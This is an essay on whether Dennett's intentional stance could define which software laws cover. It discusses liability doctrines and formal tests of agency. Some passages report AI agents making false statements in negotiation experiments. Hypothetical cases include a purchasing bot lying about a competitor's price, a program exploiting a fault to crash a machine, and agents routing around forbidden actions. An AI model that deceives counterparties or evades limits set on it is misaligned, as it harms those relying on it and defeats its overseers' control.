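# The Intentional Stance as a Basis for Regulating Software: Agents, AI Systems or Automated Decisions

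## Three ways to say which software a law covers

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted rationally on them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the idea in 1971, using a chess-playing computer as the example. It is now relevant to lawmakers, who have to say which software a law covers. Some laws cover "agents", roughly programs that pursue goals. Others cover artificial intelligence, and others cover any automated process that helps to decide something about a person.

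A loan application shows how much these choices can differ. Suppose a lender turns an applicant down after software has scored the application. The software could be a fixed points table, in which the lender's credit managers decided that five years in one job adds 40 points, a missed payment subtracts 60, and a total under 200 means a refusal. This is rule-based software, which follows instructions that people wrote and learns nothing from data. The lender might instead use a trained model, which a developer fitted to the records of old loans so that it estimates how likely a new borrower is to default. The fitting process, not a person, set the weight the model gives to a missed payment. Or the lender might use a program that requests the bank statements, looks up the employer, runs the score and emails the refusal. A program that pursues a goal through several actions without a person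 approving each one is a software agent, and if it runs on an AI model it is an AI agent.

Lenders already use software of this kind. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that AI tools now score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. The Canadian bank TD now uses an AI agent in its mortgage business, its first to go live, according to PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist*. But real products can fall between the definitions. In American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, Brad Leimer, a former head of innovation at Santander, praised the TD project partly because a human is still accountable for the final mortgage decision. If an underwriter approved every step, the tool would not meet the definition of a software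 agent just given, even if the bank called it one.

The table takes the three versions of the lender's software, adds two more, and gives a rough idea of which laws would reach them.

| Software at the lender | Law about agents | Law about AI | Law about automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points table | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Trained model that scores applicants | No | Yes | Yes |
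| AI agent that gathers records and sends the refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scripted program, with no learning, that does the same | Probably | Usually not | Yes |
| AI agent that tidies up old loan files | Yes | Yes | No |

What a law covers depends heavily on its wording. An "AI system" is whatever meets a particular statute's definition of artificial intelligence, and those definitions differ. An automated decision, in the broad sense, is a decision about a person that computation makes or shapes, whatever the technique. Rules in California and Colorado use the term automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. Some laws of this type cover only decisions in which no person plays a real part, so they would not cover a loan decision if a loan officer read the score and then made up their own mind.

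The three categories in the table overlap, but automated decisions do not include all AI, and AI does not include all agents. A law about automated decisions would miss an AI agent that wipes the lender's archive by mistake, because the agent has decided nothing about anybody. A scripted program can count as an agent even though it is not AI, and some AI, such as a scoring model, need not be an agent.

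The categories overlap because they rest on different kinds of fact. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) sorted the possible grounds for covering software into how it is made, what it is used for and what it can do. A law about AI defines its scope mainly by how software is made, a law about automated decisions by its use, and a law about agents by its abilities. The categories match these grounds only loosely. Schuett listed automated decision-making as an ability, by which he meant that software can decide without human involvement. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) distinguishes more simply between technology-neutral rules, which govern activities and their consequences, and technology-specific rules, which govern particular implementations. Agents are hard to place in either group, because calling a program goal-pursuing describes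 its behaviour without specifying a technique or a particular activity such as lending.

### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could, in principle, trace the electrical energy of the last input through the machine until it printed a reply. Predicting what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of nature is called the physical stance, and for a chess computer it would be absurdly laborious. A player who knew the program could more easily follow its instructions for the position on the board, assuming the machine works as designed. Dennett called this the design stance. People use it when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.

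The player's remaining option is to ignore both the circuits and the code. Given the machine's goal of checkmate, the constraints set by the rules of chess, and the machine's information about where the pieces stand, the player works out the most rational move and predicts that the computer will make it. In doing so, the player takes the intentional stance. Dennett (1981) later set out the steps of this method in *True Believers*. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. Finally, the predictor expects it to act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

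Design-stance predictions fail when the machine breaks down, and in general only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. Intentional predictions fail then too, and also when the program is badly designed, because the player assumes it will find good moves. Dennett still thought the intentional stance gave a person the best hope of winning, because even in 1971 the strongest chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design.

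Dennett thought it was misplaced to ask whether the chess computer really wanted to win. His definition covers any system whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A player calculates the computer's moves in the same way whether they speak of its beliefs or its information store. The definition doesn't require consciousness or moral standing. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving its program, and the physical stance when repairing its hardware.

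So the intentional stance is a method of prediction, and all three stances can be applied to the same object. Dennett held that each observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective matter. In 1981 he addressed the worry that the stance could be applied to anything, using the example of the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict, correctly, that it will not move. But everyone already knew it would not move, so the talk of belief adds no predictive power. With people, animals and some computers, such talk is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

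Dennett defended that objectivity by imagining Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone, without mentioning what the broker wanted. They would still miss something real. Different people can order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different movements, all with the same effect on the market, and only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and intentions can see what those orders have in common. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for people who work on AI safety, concludes that they should ask how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given the information they have, rather than debate whether it "is" one.

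Dennett's example of the low end of the scale is a thermostat. An observer can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, and can predict from this that it will turn on the boiler. An engineer doesn't need to talk that way. The "beliefs" are also very thin, because the same mechanism connected to a different sensor would control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so hardly anything about it concerns heat. Dennett then imagined improving the device step by step, with an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is chilly, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to move the device to another job and more natural to say that its beliefs are about this room and its temperature. Dennett found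 "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to a person, which makes it difficult to draft a statute that needs a yes-or-no test.

The same three stances apply to the lender's software. An applicant with a copy of the points table can predict the result by adding up the points, which is the design stance, and gains nothing from supposing that the table "wants" to avoid bad payers. In this respect the table is like the lectern, or at most the thermostat. With the trained model, a developer can predict that a worse payment record will usually lower the score, because the model is meant to estimate default, but may struggle to predict a given score without running it. The intentional stance starts to become useful with the AI agent that chases documents. A loan officer who assumes that the agent is trying to complete the file and has noticed a missing payslip can predict that it will write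 to the applicant or the employer, even if no one programmed that step. If the server room floods, the physical stance is the one to use for all three systems.

A law built on the stance would therefore have to specify whose predictions count, a question Dennett could leave open. The engineer who built the agent and the applicant who receives its emails know very different things about it.

### Trigger, danger and duty-holder

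People who argue about these laws sometimes ask whether the right "unit" of regulation is the model, the system, the agent or perhaps the company. They are using one word for three questions that can have different answers.

A law's trigger is what brings it into play, for instance the presence of an AI system or the making of a decision about a person. The problem the law is meant to guard against might be unfair refusals, errors that no one can explain, or software that pursues a goal its owner never intended. The duty-holder is the person or company that has to comply. In the lending case, that could be the developer (called the "provider" in EU law), which built the scoring model, or the deployer, which is the lender that uses it.

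Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes some level. A fact about the company would then trigger the law, even though the dangers they have in mind come from software, such as systems that deceive their users and developers or that enable large cyberattacks. The duties would often concern the company's procedures. Either the company or the AI system could therefore fairly be called the "unit" of such a law.

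Whether a law applies can also depend on what a program does or how it reaches the customer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) matches an AI agent's individual actions to the European statutes they trigger, and a single agent may come under several at once. The EU's cybersecurity law for digital products covers an agent inside a piece of hardware, but may not cover the same agent if a firm offers it purely as a web service.

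Choosing who must comply also causes disputes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents and found that the boundary between a model and the system built around it is often unclear, which makes it hard to tell who has which duty. It cites a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the app's developers rather than the underlying model, because components the developers had added around the model led it to produce the material.

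The intentional stance could apply at any of the three points. A legislature could use it as the trigger, so that the law applies to software that pursues goals. It could instead choose another trigger, such as company size or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and use the stance only to describe the danger, as when a rule requires a developer to test whether a model pursues aims contrary to its instructions. The stance might also help settle who is responsible for the result, if courts came to ask on whose behalf the software was acting. This last use could lead people to confuse software agents with legal agents. A legal agent is a person or company with authority to act for another, the principal. Software is not a legal agent under present law, however well the intentional stance predicts its behavior.

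### What a good definition has to do

A law must define whatever triggers it, and scholars largely agree on what they want from the definition. It should not be over-inclusive, covering things that don't pose the risk, or under-inclusive, missing things that do. Schuett measures both against the law's objective, and the lending case shows why. A law about trained models would cover the model that sorts the lender's junk mail but not a points table that marks down a whole neighbourhood. That definition is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive if the law aims to stop unfair refusals, but leaving out the points table is right if the aim is to control errors that arise when software learns from data. Firms also need to be able to apply the definition in advance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that when they can't, some companies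 do more than the law requires out of caution, others unintentionally do less and incur penalties, and the public pays for the extra litigation. Sun and colleagues think a non-specialist should be able to decide from the text alone whether the law applies. The definition should also survive technical change, so drafters often prefer to describe what software does instead of how it works.

These demands conflict. A number is easy to apply, but it is usually a proxy for something else. Training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk, and the Institute's paper warns that such stacked proxies tend to drift from their purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to guide the state's lawmakers, also points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test the model's abilities only once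 it exists and learn its effect on the public only after release. Under a definition that tracks real-world harm more closely, firms may therefore learn too late that the law covers them. The report adds that outsiders should be able to check the quantity a law uses, so that a firm isn't the sole judge of whether the law covers it.

Any definition of what a law covers also gives firms a reason to fall outside it. Regulatory arbitrage in software means changing a product, its label or its paperwork to escape a rule while the activity stays the same. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes several versions. Some exploit differences between countries, as when a company moves its users' data to a place with weaker privacy law. Others exploit categories within one country, where firms may try to change how the definition applies to them. Pollman borrows an example from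 the legal scholar Kristelia García, in which the internet radio company Pandora bought an ordinary radio station to count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties. Pollman argues that firms don't do this more often partly because public disapproval can harm them and because they can seldom choose one law without accepting others bundled with it.

The lender could avoid each kind of law and still give applicants the same answers. Under a law about AI, it could copy the trained model's scores into a long lookup table and call the result a points system. Under a law about agents, it might hire a clerk to click "approve" before each email goes out. If the law covered only decisions that software makes alone, a loan officer could sign every refusal unread. If the officer did read the files and overturned one refusal in ten, the lender would leave the law's scope in the same way, but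 this would not be arbitrage, because the activity would have changed. Someone who saw only the signed letter could not tell whether the officer had read the file.

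## Arguments for and against treating software as having goals in law

The rules on contracts, fraud and mistakes often depend on what someone believed or intended, but programs now make deals that no person reads. Some legal scholars think courts should treat such a program as having beliefs and intentions. Others think this is unnecessary or even harmful, because only the people behind the program can pay damages, explain their actions and change their behavior.

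### Why a useful prediction might be enough

The intentional stance helps Dennett's chess player predict the computer's moves because the computer plays well and is too complex to predict in other ways. A sceptic can accept this and still suspect that the computer's goals exist only in the observer's mind, which would make them an awkward basis for a legal duty.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot in such a picture takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with some stray dots, it is shorter to describe the bars and then list the strays. Pure noise has no description shorter than the full list. Dennett counted a pattern as real when a shorter description exists, even if nobody has found it yet.

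Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule, based only on each cell's eight neighbours. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer who knows the rule could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realises that the computer is playing chess only has to look for White's best move. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

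Whether treating software as having goals makes it easier to predict is a matter of fact. Dennett illustrated this with gambling, saying that people who bet on a real pattern make money in the long run, whereas astrologers get rich only by selling their patterns to others. How many errors to accept is a separate question, and depends partly on how dangerous the errors are. A chess player can tolerate a few bad predictions, but a regulator deciding which hospital software needs a safety test may not be able to.

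### From predictions to contracts and torts

Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive automata and the law*, applied the intentional stance to legal doctrine. If words such as "believe" and "intend" apply only to humans, lawmakers have two unattractive options: remove those words from the law, or write a second set of rules for machines, under which nearly identical deals may have different outcomes. Sartor preferred to interpret the words so that they apply to both humans and machines. On this reading, a program believes something when one of its internal states tracks the facts and helps it respond to them properly. It has a goal when an internal state keeps it working towards a result and ends once the result occurs. A shopping site that stores a false name typed in by a customer therefore has a false belief, and the customer has deceived it.

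The legal argument for treating software as having goals depends on delegation. Someone who uses a program to buy goods, so as not to think about each contract, hasn't seen the contracts it will make, and it would be a fiction to say they intended each one. Sartor argued that the contracts bind the user because the user intended to delegate the decisions. But where a legal rule depends on what the contracting party knew or meant, the user may have known or meant nothing about that particular contract. The program's own states are then used instead, without giving the program any rights or duties.

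One of Sartor's examples is a program that sells old jewellery from a database. The database wrongly lists a gold ring as gold-coated silver, so the program offers it for €20. A buyer accepts, although the photograph clearly shows the words "solid gold 18 K". If only the messages count, the buyer keeps the ring. Many legal systems would let a human seller cancel after an important mistake that the buyer could recognise, and Sartor wanted the same result here. A court could probably reach that result with less theory, by comparing what the database recorded with what any reasonable buyer would have noticed.

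The other example is harder to dismiss. A program sends another computer an ordinary message offering €75, and the message triggers a fault that crashes the machine. If the program was only making an offer, the crash was an accident and the program's user should owe nothing. If the program had discovered the fault and sent the same message in order to cause the crash, Sartor would make the user pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing. Without this liability, firms would have an incentive to build programs that exploit such faults with innocent-looking messages. Asking whether the firm designed the program to cause crashes would catch some of these cases, but not those in which the program found the fault by itself.

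Sartor was less convincing on how anyone would establish a program's goals. He described two draughts programs that always make the same moves, one by calculating and the other by looking up each position in a table. An observer who judges by behaviour must attribute the same goals to both, while one who looks inside might attribute them only to the first. Sartor thought lawyers needn't choose between these approaches, since goal-like behaviour usually comes from goal-like internal states. But a lender that copies a model's scores into a lookup table to escape a law about AI creates an exception, because the table gives the same scores without the model's internal states.

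### Trustees, legal agents and companies

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else, and whether one could ever claim constitutional rights. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), wanted courts to treat programs as legal agents of the people who use them. A program's agreements would then bind its user, and what the program knew could count as the user's knowledge. Sartor saw no present need to give software legal personality. He thought a company that trades through software could serve the same purpose, with its own capital to pay creditors. Several American states have since ruled out legal personality for AI.

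The company is the best precedent for an agent that isn't a human being. In their work on how groups can hold views of their own, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this one. Three directors agree to build a plant only if demand is strong and the site is safe. The first believes both, the second believes only that demand is strong, and the third believes only that the site is safe. Each condition gets two votes, so a board that votes on each condition separately will build the plant, even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares such groups with AI systems, as two kinds of non-human agent that raise similar problems of responsibility.

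The comparison shows that lawyers can cope with agents that have no single human mind, but not that they can deal with software as they deal with companies. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. The authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace these people. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. If a bank runs the agent, the authorities can still turn to the bank's officers, so Rajagopalan's point applies most strongly to agents that nobody admits to running.

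### Was intent ever about minds?

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, argue that lawyers have never relied on real mental states. (Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI agents and related tools for legal and compliance work, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome.) In a well-known Virginia case, the court enforced a man's signed agreement to sell his farm, although he said he was joking, because his words and conduct had looked serious to the buyer. Courts convict companies of crimes by imputing an employee's state of mind to the firm. In tort law, a person can count as intending a harm that they knew was practically certain, whether or not they wanted it.

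Intent can be viewed as a legal tool for deciding when a promise binds, who deserves blame and who should bear a risk. Lawyers can ask whether treating a program's conduct as intentional would serve one of those purposes, without asking whether the program has a mind. Gervais and Nay separate this question from legal personhood and attribute the program's conduct to human principals, such as its developer or deployer. The answer can vary by area of law, so a program's conduct might count as intentional in a tort case but not in a criminal one.

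They support this with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent tried 50 times to set up a working web server while the experimenters' software removed components, blocked permissions and corrupted files. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. Gervais and Nay compare this with the way courts infer purpose from persistence. But persistence seems to be weaker evidence of purpose in software than in people, who could be doing other things. A thermostat, or a script working through a fixed list of repairs, would never change its goal either. The agent's workarounds are better evidence, since it sometimes changed programming language or wrote missing parts by hand.

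The second experiment is more useful to a court. Two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 simulated sessions and reached a deal every time, but they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints. Gervais and Nay conclude that a firm using such an agent to negotiate should expect it to make some false statements. This conclusion does not depend on any particular view of the agent's mind.

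In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) observe that current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a rule that requires intent might let everyone escape liability for what the programs do. They propose holding the people who design, train and use the programs to an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone was thinking.

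Ayres and Balkin's best argument concerns why the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind. In American libel law, a public figure must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. This rule leaves some harmful falsehoods unpunished so that people aren't afraid to speak. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its makers the same protection. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for somebody, they compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and ask whether the developer took reasonable steps in choosing the training data, testing the model and filtering its output.

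The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin's essay as an example of the view that AI can't have intentions and that responsibility must always go back to a human. But Ayres and Balkin would also have courts ascribe intentions to programs where necessary, by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Under both proposals, people and companies would pay. The remaining dispute is whether anyone has to find out what the program was trying to do. A presumption about foreseeable consequences doesn't require that, so it can work without the intentional stance.

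### Thermostats, rival observers and blame

Dennett's critics have long complained that the intentional stance can be applied to too many things. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) points out that any object qualifies if people can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. Requiring the prediction to be useful may exclude lecterns, but thermostats are harder to exclude, and a statute covering everything that pursues a goal in this sense would apply to most boilers in the country.

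The best reply is in the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, which suggests that talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this test because the same simple mechanism explains every time it turns on the heating. An AI agent that needs a missing payslip for a loan file might email the applicant on Monday, try the employer on Tuesday and search an old file on Wednesday. The obvious link between these actions is that each could complete the loan file. The test is sensible, but a judge would still have to decide how different the episodes are. Formal measures of agency are meant to replace that judgement with a calculation.

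It is also hard to say whose interpretation of the software's goals counts. Dennett's account of real patterns rules out arbitrary interpretations, since an observer can't make a pattern predictive just by wanting it to be. But Dennett conceded that two observers might both predict someone well for years, using somewhat different accounts of that person's beliefs, and then disagree about one momentous decision. The observer who got that decision wrong might not have the worse account, because the other will have made mistakes elsewhere. If both patterns are equally real, Dennett thought, the choice between them is up to the observer.

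That is a serious problem for a court, which usually has to decide about one act. Two experts could explain 10,000 of an agent's messages equally well and still disagree about whether message 10,001 was a lie. The concession therefore weakens Sartor's proposal more than it weakens a law that merely covers goal-pursuing software. Applying that law would only require both experts to agree that the agent pursues goals.

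Dennett also saw limits to what the stance can explain. He compared explaining behavior by beliefs and goals to taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay by explaining how the thing works. If an agent deletes a customer's records, saying "it wanted to free up space" may help an investigator predict what it will do next, but the investigator can't tell from this whether to change the training, the instructions or the access permissions.

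The last worry is that firms could shift blame to their software. Once a judge says that a bot lied, the firm that owns it can describe the lie as the bot's decision. Ayres and Balkin avoid this by describing AI as technology that some people use in ways that affect others. Gervais and Nay reply that calling software a mere tool can also help firms avoid blame, since the developer, the deployer and the user can each point to its unpredictability. That excuse no longer works if the law attributes the bot's conduct to a principal.

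This seems right, but someone still has to decide which firm is the principal. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled, which leaves much room for dispute when one company trained the model, another built the agent and a third wrote its instructions. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a different legal fiction, also meant to trace culpability in AI systems. Experiments can test whether the word "agent" changes whom people blame.

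### A purchasing bot gives a false price

An invented case shows how much the choice of rule matters. A bakery chain uses an AI agent to buy flour. The agent tells a mill that a competitor has offered €36 a sack. The mill cuts its price from €40 to €37, and the chain buys 1,000 sacks. In fact, the competitor had offered €41. The mill has lost €3,000 and sues.

In one version of what happened, the agent's records show that it had the €41 offer, planned to push the price down, and wrote €36. In the other, it mistook an old price list for a new offer.

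Fraud typically requires that the speaker knew the statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the other side to rely on it. If the court looks only for a human with that state of mind, the mill loses in both versions, because nobody at the bakery saw the message. If the court ascribes knowledge and intent to the agent, as Sartor would, the first version is a lie and the chain pays, while the second is an honest mistake and not fraud.

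Under an objective standard, the court instead asks whether the bakery tested the agent and had the agent's price claims checked against real offers before they went out. The mill could cite the negotiation experiments to show that invented constraints were a foreseeable risk. Under strict liability, the bakery pays damages for the false statement however careful it was.

| What happened | Human intent required | Intent ascribed to the agent | Reasonable care | Strict liability |
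|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had the true price; bakery did no checks | Mill loses | Mill wins | Mill wins | Mill wins |
| Agent had the true price; bakery took reasonable care | Mill loses | Mill wins | Mill loses | Mill wins |
| Agent misread an old list; bakery did no checks | Mill loses | Mill loses | Mill wins | Mill wins |
| Agent misread an old list; bakery took reasonable care | Mill loses | Mill loses | Mill loses | Mill wins |

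The table simplifies the law and covers only a claim for money. In England and the United States, a court may also let a party out of a contract over an innocent but important misstatement.

The second row is a problem for Ayres and Balkin, who hold that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a human buyer had told this lie while doing their job, the bakery would normally have been liable however carefully it had trained them. Under a reasonable-care rule, using software would reduce the bakery's liability. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin would have to use either strict liability or their other strategy, ascribing the intention to the program.

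The third row is a problem for the other side. The mill loses the same €3,000, and the bakery has been just as careless as in the first row, but a court that looks only for fraud rejects the mill's claim because of what the agent's records show. Those records belong to the bakery, and a firm that expects this rule has a reason to keep fewer of them. This is why Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a defendant that can't reconstruct what its system did. The agent's written plan also may not reflect what produced the message.

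On balance, the objective standard seems the better default for this kind of case. It relies on evidence about testing and supervision, which courts know how to assess, and it covers honest errors as well as lies. Ascribed intent is useful in the second row and in cases like Sartor's €75 message, where only the purpose distinguishes an attack from an accident.

### From "predicted as an agent" to "covered by the law"

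Even if everyone agrees that the flour buyer is best predicted as an agent, concluding that a law should apply to it for that reason requires three more premises: that pursuing goals causes the harm or makes it worse, that firms can tell in advance whether their software pursues goals, and that no simpler trigger would cover the same cases.

Dennett's favourite example, the chess computer, is about the clearest case of software that people predict by its goals, yet nobody needs protection from it. The lender's points table has no meaningful goals and can still refuse a loan unfairly. In the flour case, the bakery could replace the agent with a simple script that always claims a rival bid 10% below the mill's price, or an employee could paste a chatbot's false sentence into an email. The mill would lose its money in the same way, so there is little reason for a rule against false price claims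 to depend on whether an agent made them.

The law faced a similar question with animals before it did with software. People predict what dogs and tigers will do from what the animals want, but the law has mostly not asked what an animal intended. According to Gervais and Nay, the rules put the risk on owners and keepers, for example when they knew that an animal was dangerous. Tigers and rabbits both pursue goals, but only tigers are dangerous enough to need a strong cage. Gervais and Nay add that AI systems, unlike animals, have designers whose choices a court can examine. That is a good reason to put duties on the designers, but a legislature would still have to decide which systems to cover.

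None of these authors quite argues for "agent" as a trigger. Sartor wanted courts to interpret what a program had done once a dispute arose, and hoped this would sometimes make new legislation unnecessary. Gervais and Nay reject a single yes-or-no category and offer five factors for deciding when to treat conduct as intentional. Two of them, initiative and persistence, concern the pursuit of goals. The other three are whether the system invites people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting is, and a plain scoring model could raise concerns on all three.

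The inference is more plausible when the danger comes from the pursuit of a goal itself. If a bank forbids a scripted program from taking an action, the program stops or fails. An AI agent may look for another way to get the same result, so a list of forbidden actions protects the bank less well, and duties to restrict the agent's access or to keep a working off switch make more sense. *Law-Following AI* (2025) warns that agents could do many of the things that are illegal when people do them, and proposes designing agents to obey the law. But even this paper defines an AI agent by its competence, as a system that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert. A tester could check that without deciding what goals the system has.

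## Mathematical tests for whether a system is an agent

A law that covers software because it pursues goals needs a test that gives the same answer for a program no matter which inspector applies it. Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, have tried to turn the intentional stance into a calculation.

### A goal or a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of explaining what a system has done. A "device" explanation links inputs directly to outputs, as in "if the room is cold, start heating". An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. The test then calculates:

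P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability that the agent explanations give to the observed actions, weighted by how plausible each goal seemed beforehand. D is the same average for the device explanations. The agent and device explanations start with equal chances as groups, but the result still depends on the starting weights within each group, called priors. One option is to favour short explanations by halving the prior for each extra bit in an explanation's description.

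A thermostat is a borderline case under this test because its mechanism and its goal are about equally easy to describe. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the network that suggests moves is a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short, so the agent explanation is better. This reasoning is a problem for a law about agents because the lender's trained scoring model is also a long list of numbers, and its purpose, estimating defaults accurately, is also easy to state. The test might therefore class the model as an agent even though it only produces scores.

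Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible mechanisms were rules that chose each move from the previous one and whatever was directly in front. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the test favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the test favoured the agent explanation only when the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

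An invented example shows how much the priors can matter. Suppose the lender's program makes ten moves while chasing a missing payslip, with four options each time. Random choices would produce that sequence with probability 0.25^10, or about 0.00000095. The explanation "it is trying to complete the file" has a prior of 1/16 and gives each observed move a probability of 0.9. Multiplying 1/16 by 0.9^10 gives about 0.022, far higher than the figure for random choices. But a fixed script might reproduce all ten moves exactly.

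| Prior for the script | Prior × fit, script | Prior × fit, goal | Probability that the program is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.0625 | 0.022 | 26% |
| 1/256 | 0.0039 | 0.022 | 85% |

The program does the same thing in both rows. The result depends on whether the script's prior, which someone has to choose, is above or below about 1/46. Basing the prior on the script's length still leaves a choice, because the length depends on the programming language. Watching for longer may not help either. If the script kept predicting perfectly and the goal explanation stayed at 0.9 per move, the script would overtake it after 17 more moves even in the second row. An inspector would learn more by changing the circumstances and seeing what the program did.

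### Changing what actions lead to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) based their definition on that kind of experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly blocks water very well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues objected that the test in *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does, so it might wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

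Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. In symbols, they look for

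P(R | do(U = u)) ≠ P(R | do(U = u′))

where R is the mouse's rule for choosing, U is the rule for where the cheese appears, and "do" means that the experimenters set it themselves. They also check that the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location once its choice no longer affects anything. A similar check separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop caring how slippery the ice is.

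By this definition, an installed thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most programs trained by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the finished program isn't. They consider this an insight into where simple agents get their goals, but it complicates legislation, because the law would have to say whether a product includes the company that keeps retraining it.

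Kenton and colleagues worked through examples on paper and did not test working software. One example was a content recommender that chooses posts using a model of what a user will click. An earlier analysis had found that this design gave the recommender no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues showed that this finding may be wrong if the model was fitted to past clicks, because the recommender's behaviour would then depend on how people react to its recommendations.

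They also proved that the method identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions. One is that every agent always makes the best available choice. Another fails when a person and a robot share the same goal, and the method then treats them as one agent. A regulator trying to separate a loan officer's decisions from an AI assistant's would have the same problem. Even so, the definition has spread, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it under the name "functional agency".

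### A score instead of a yes or no

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a weakness in the *Discovering Agents* method, which requires the tester to label some variables as "mechanisms". The method finds an agent in the mouse example only when those labels are included, though the situation is essentially the same without them. The researchers also thought a graded measure would fit Dennett's view better.

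Their score measures how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. The tester writes the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success, from the worst possible to perfect, the tester then works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to assume anything else about the system. The score uses whichever of these models predicts best:

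score = highest average of Σ [log p − log(1/n)]

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the system's choice, n is the number of options, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because that is equally unlikely to be an accident.

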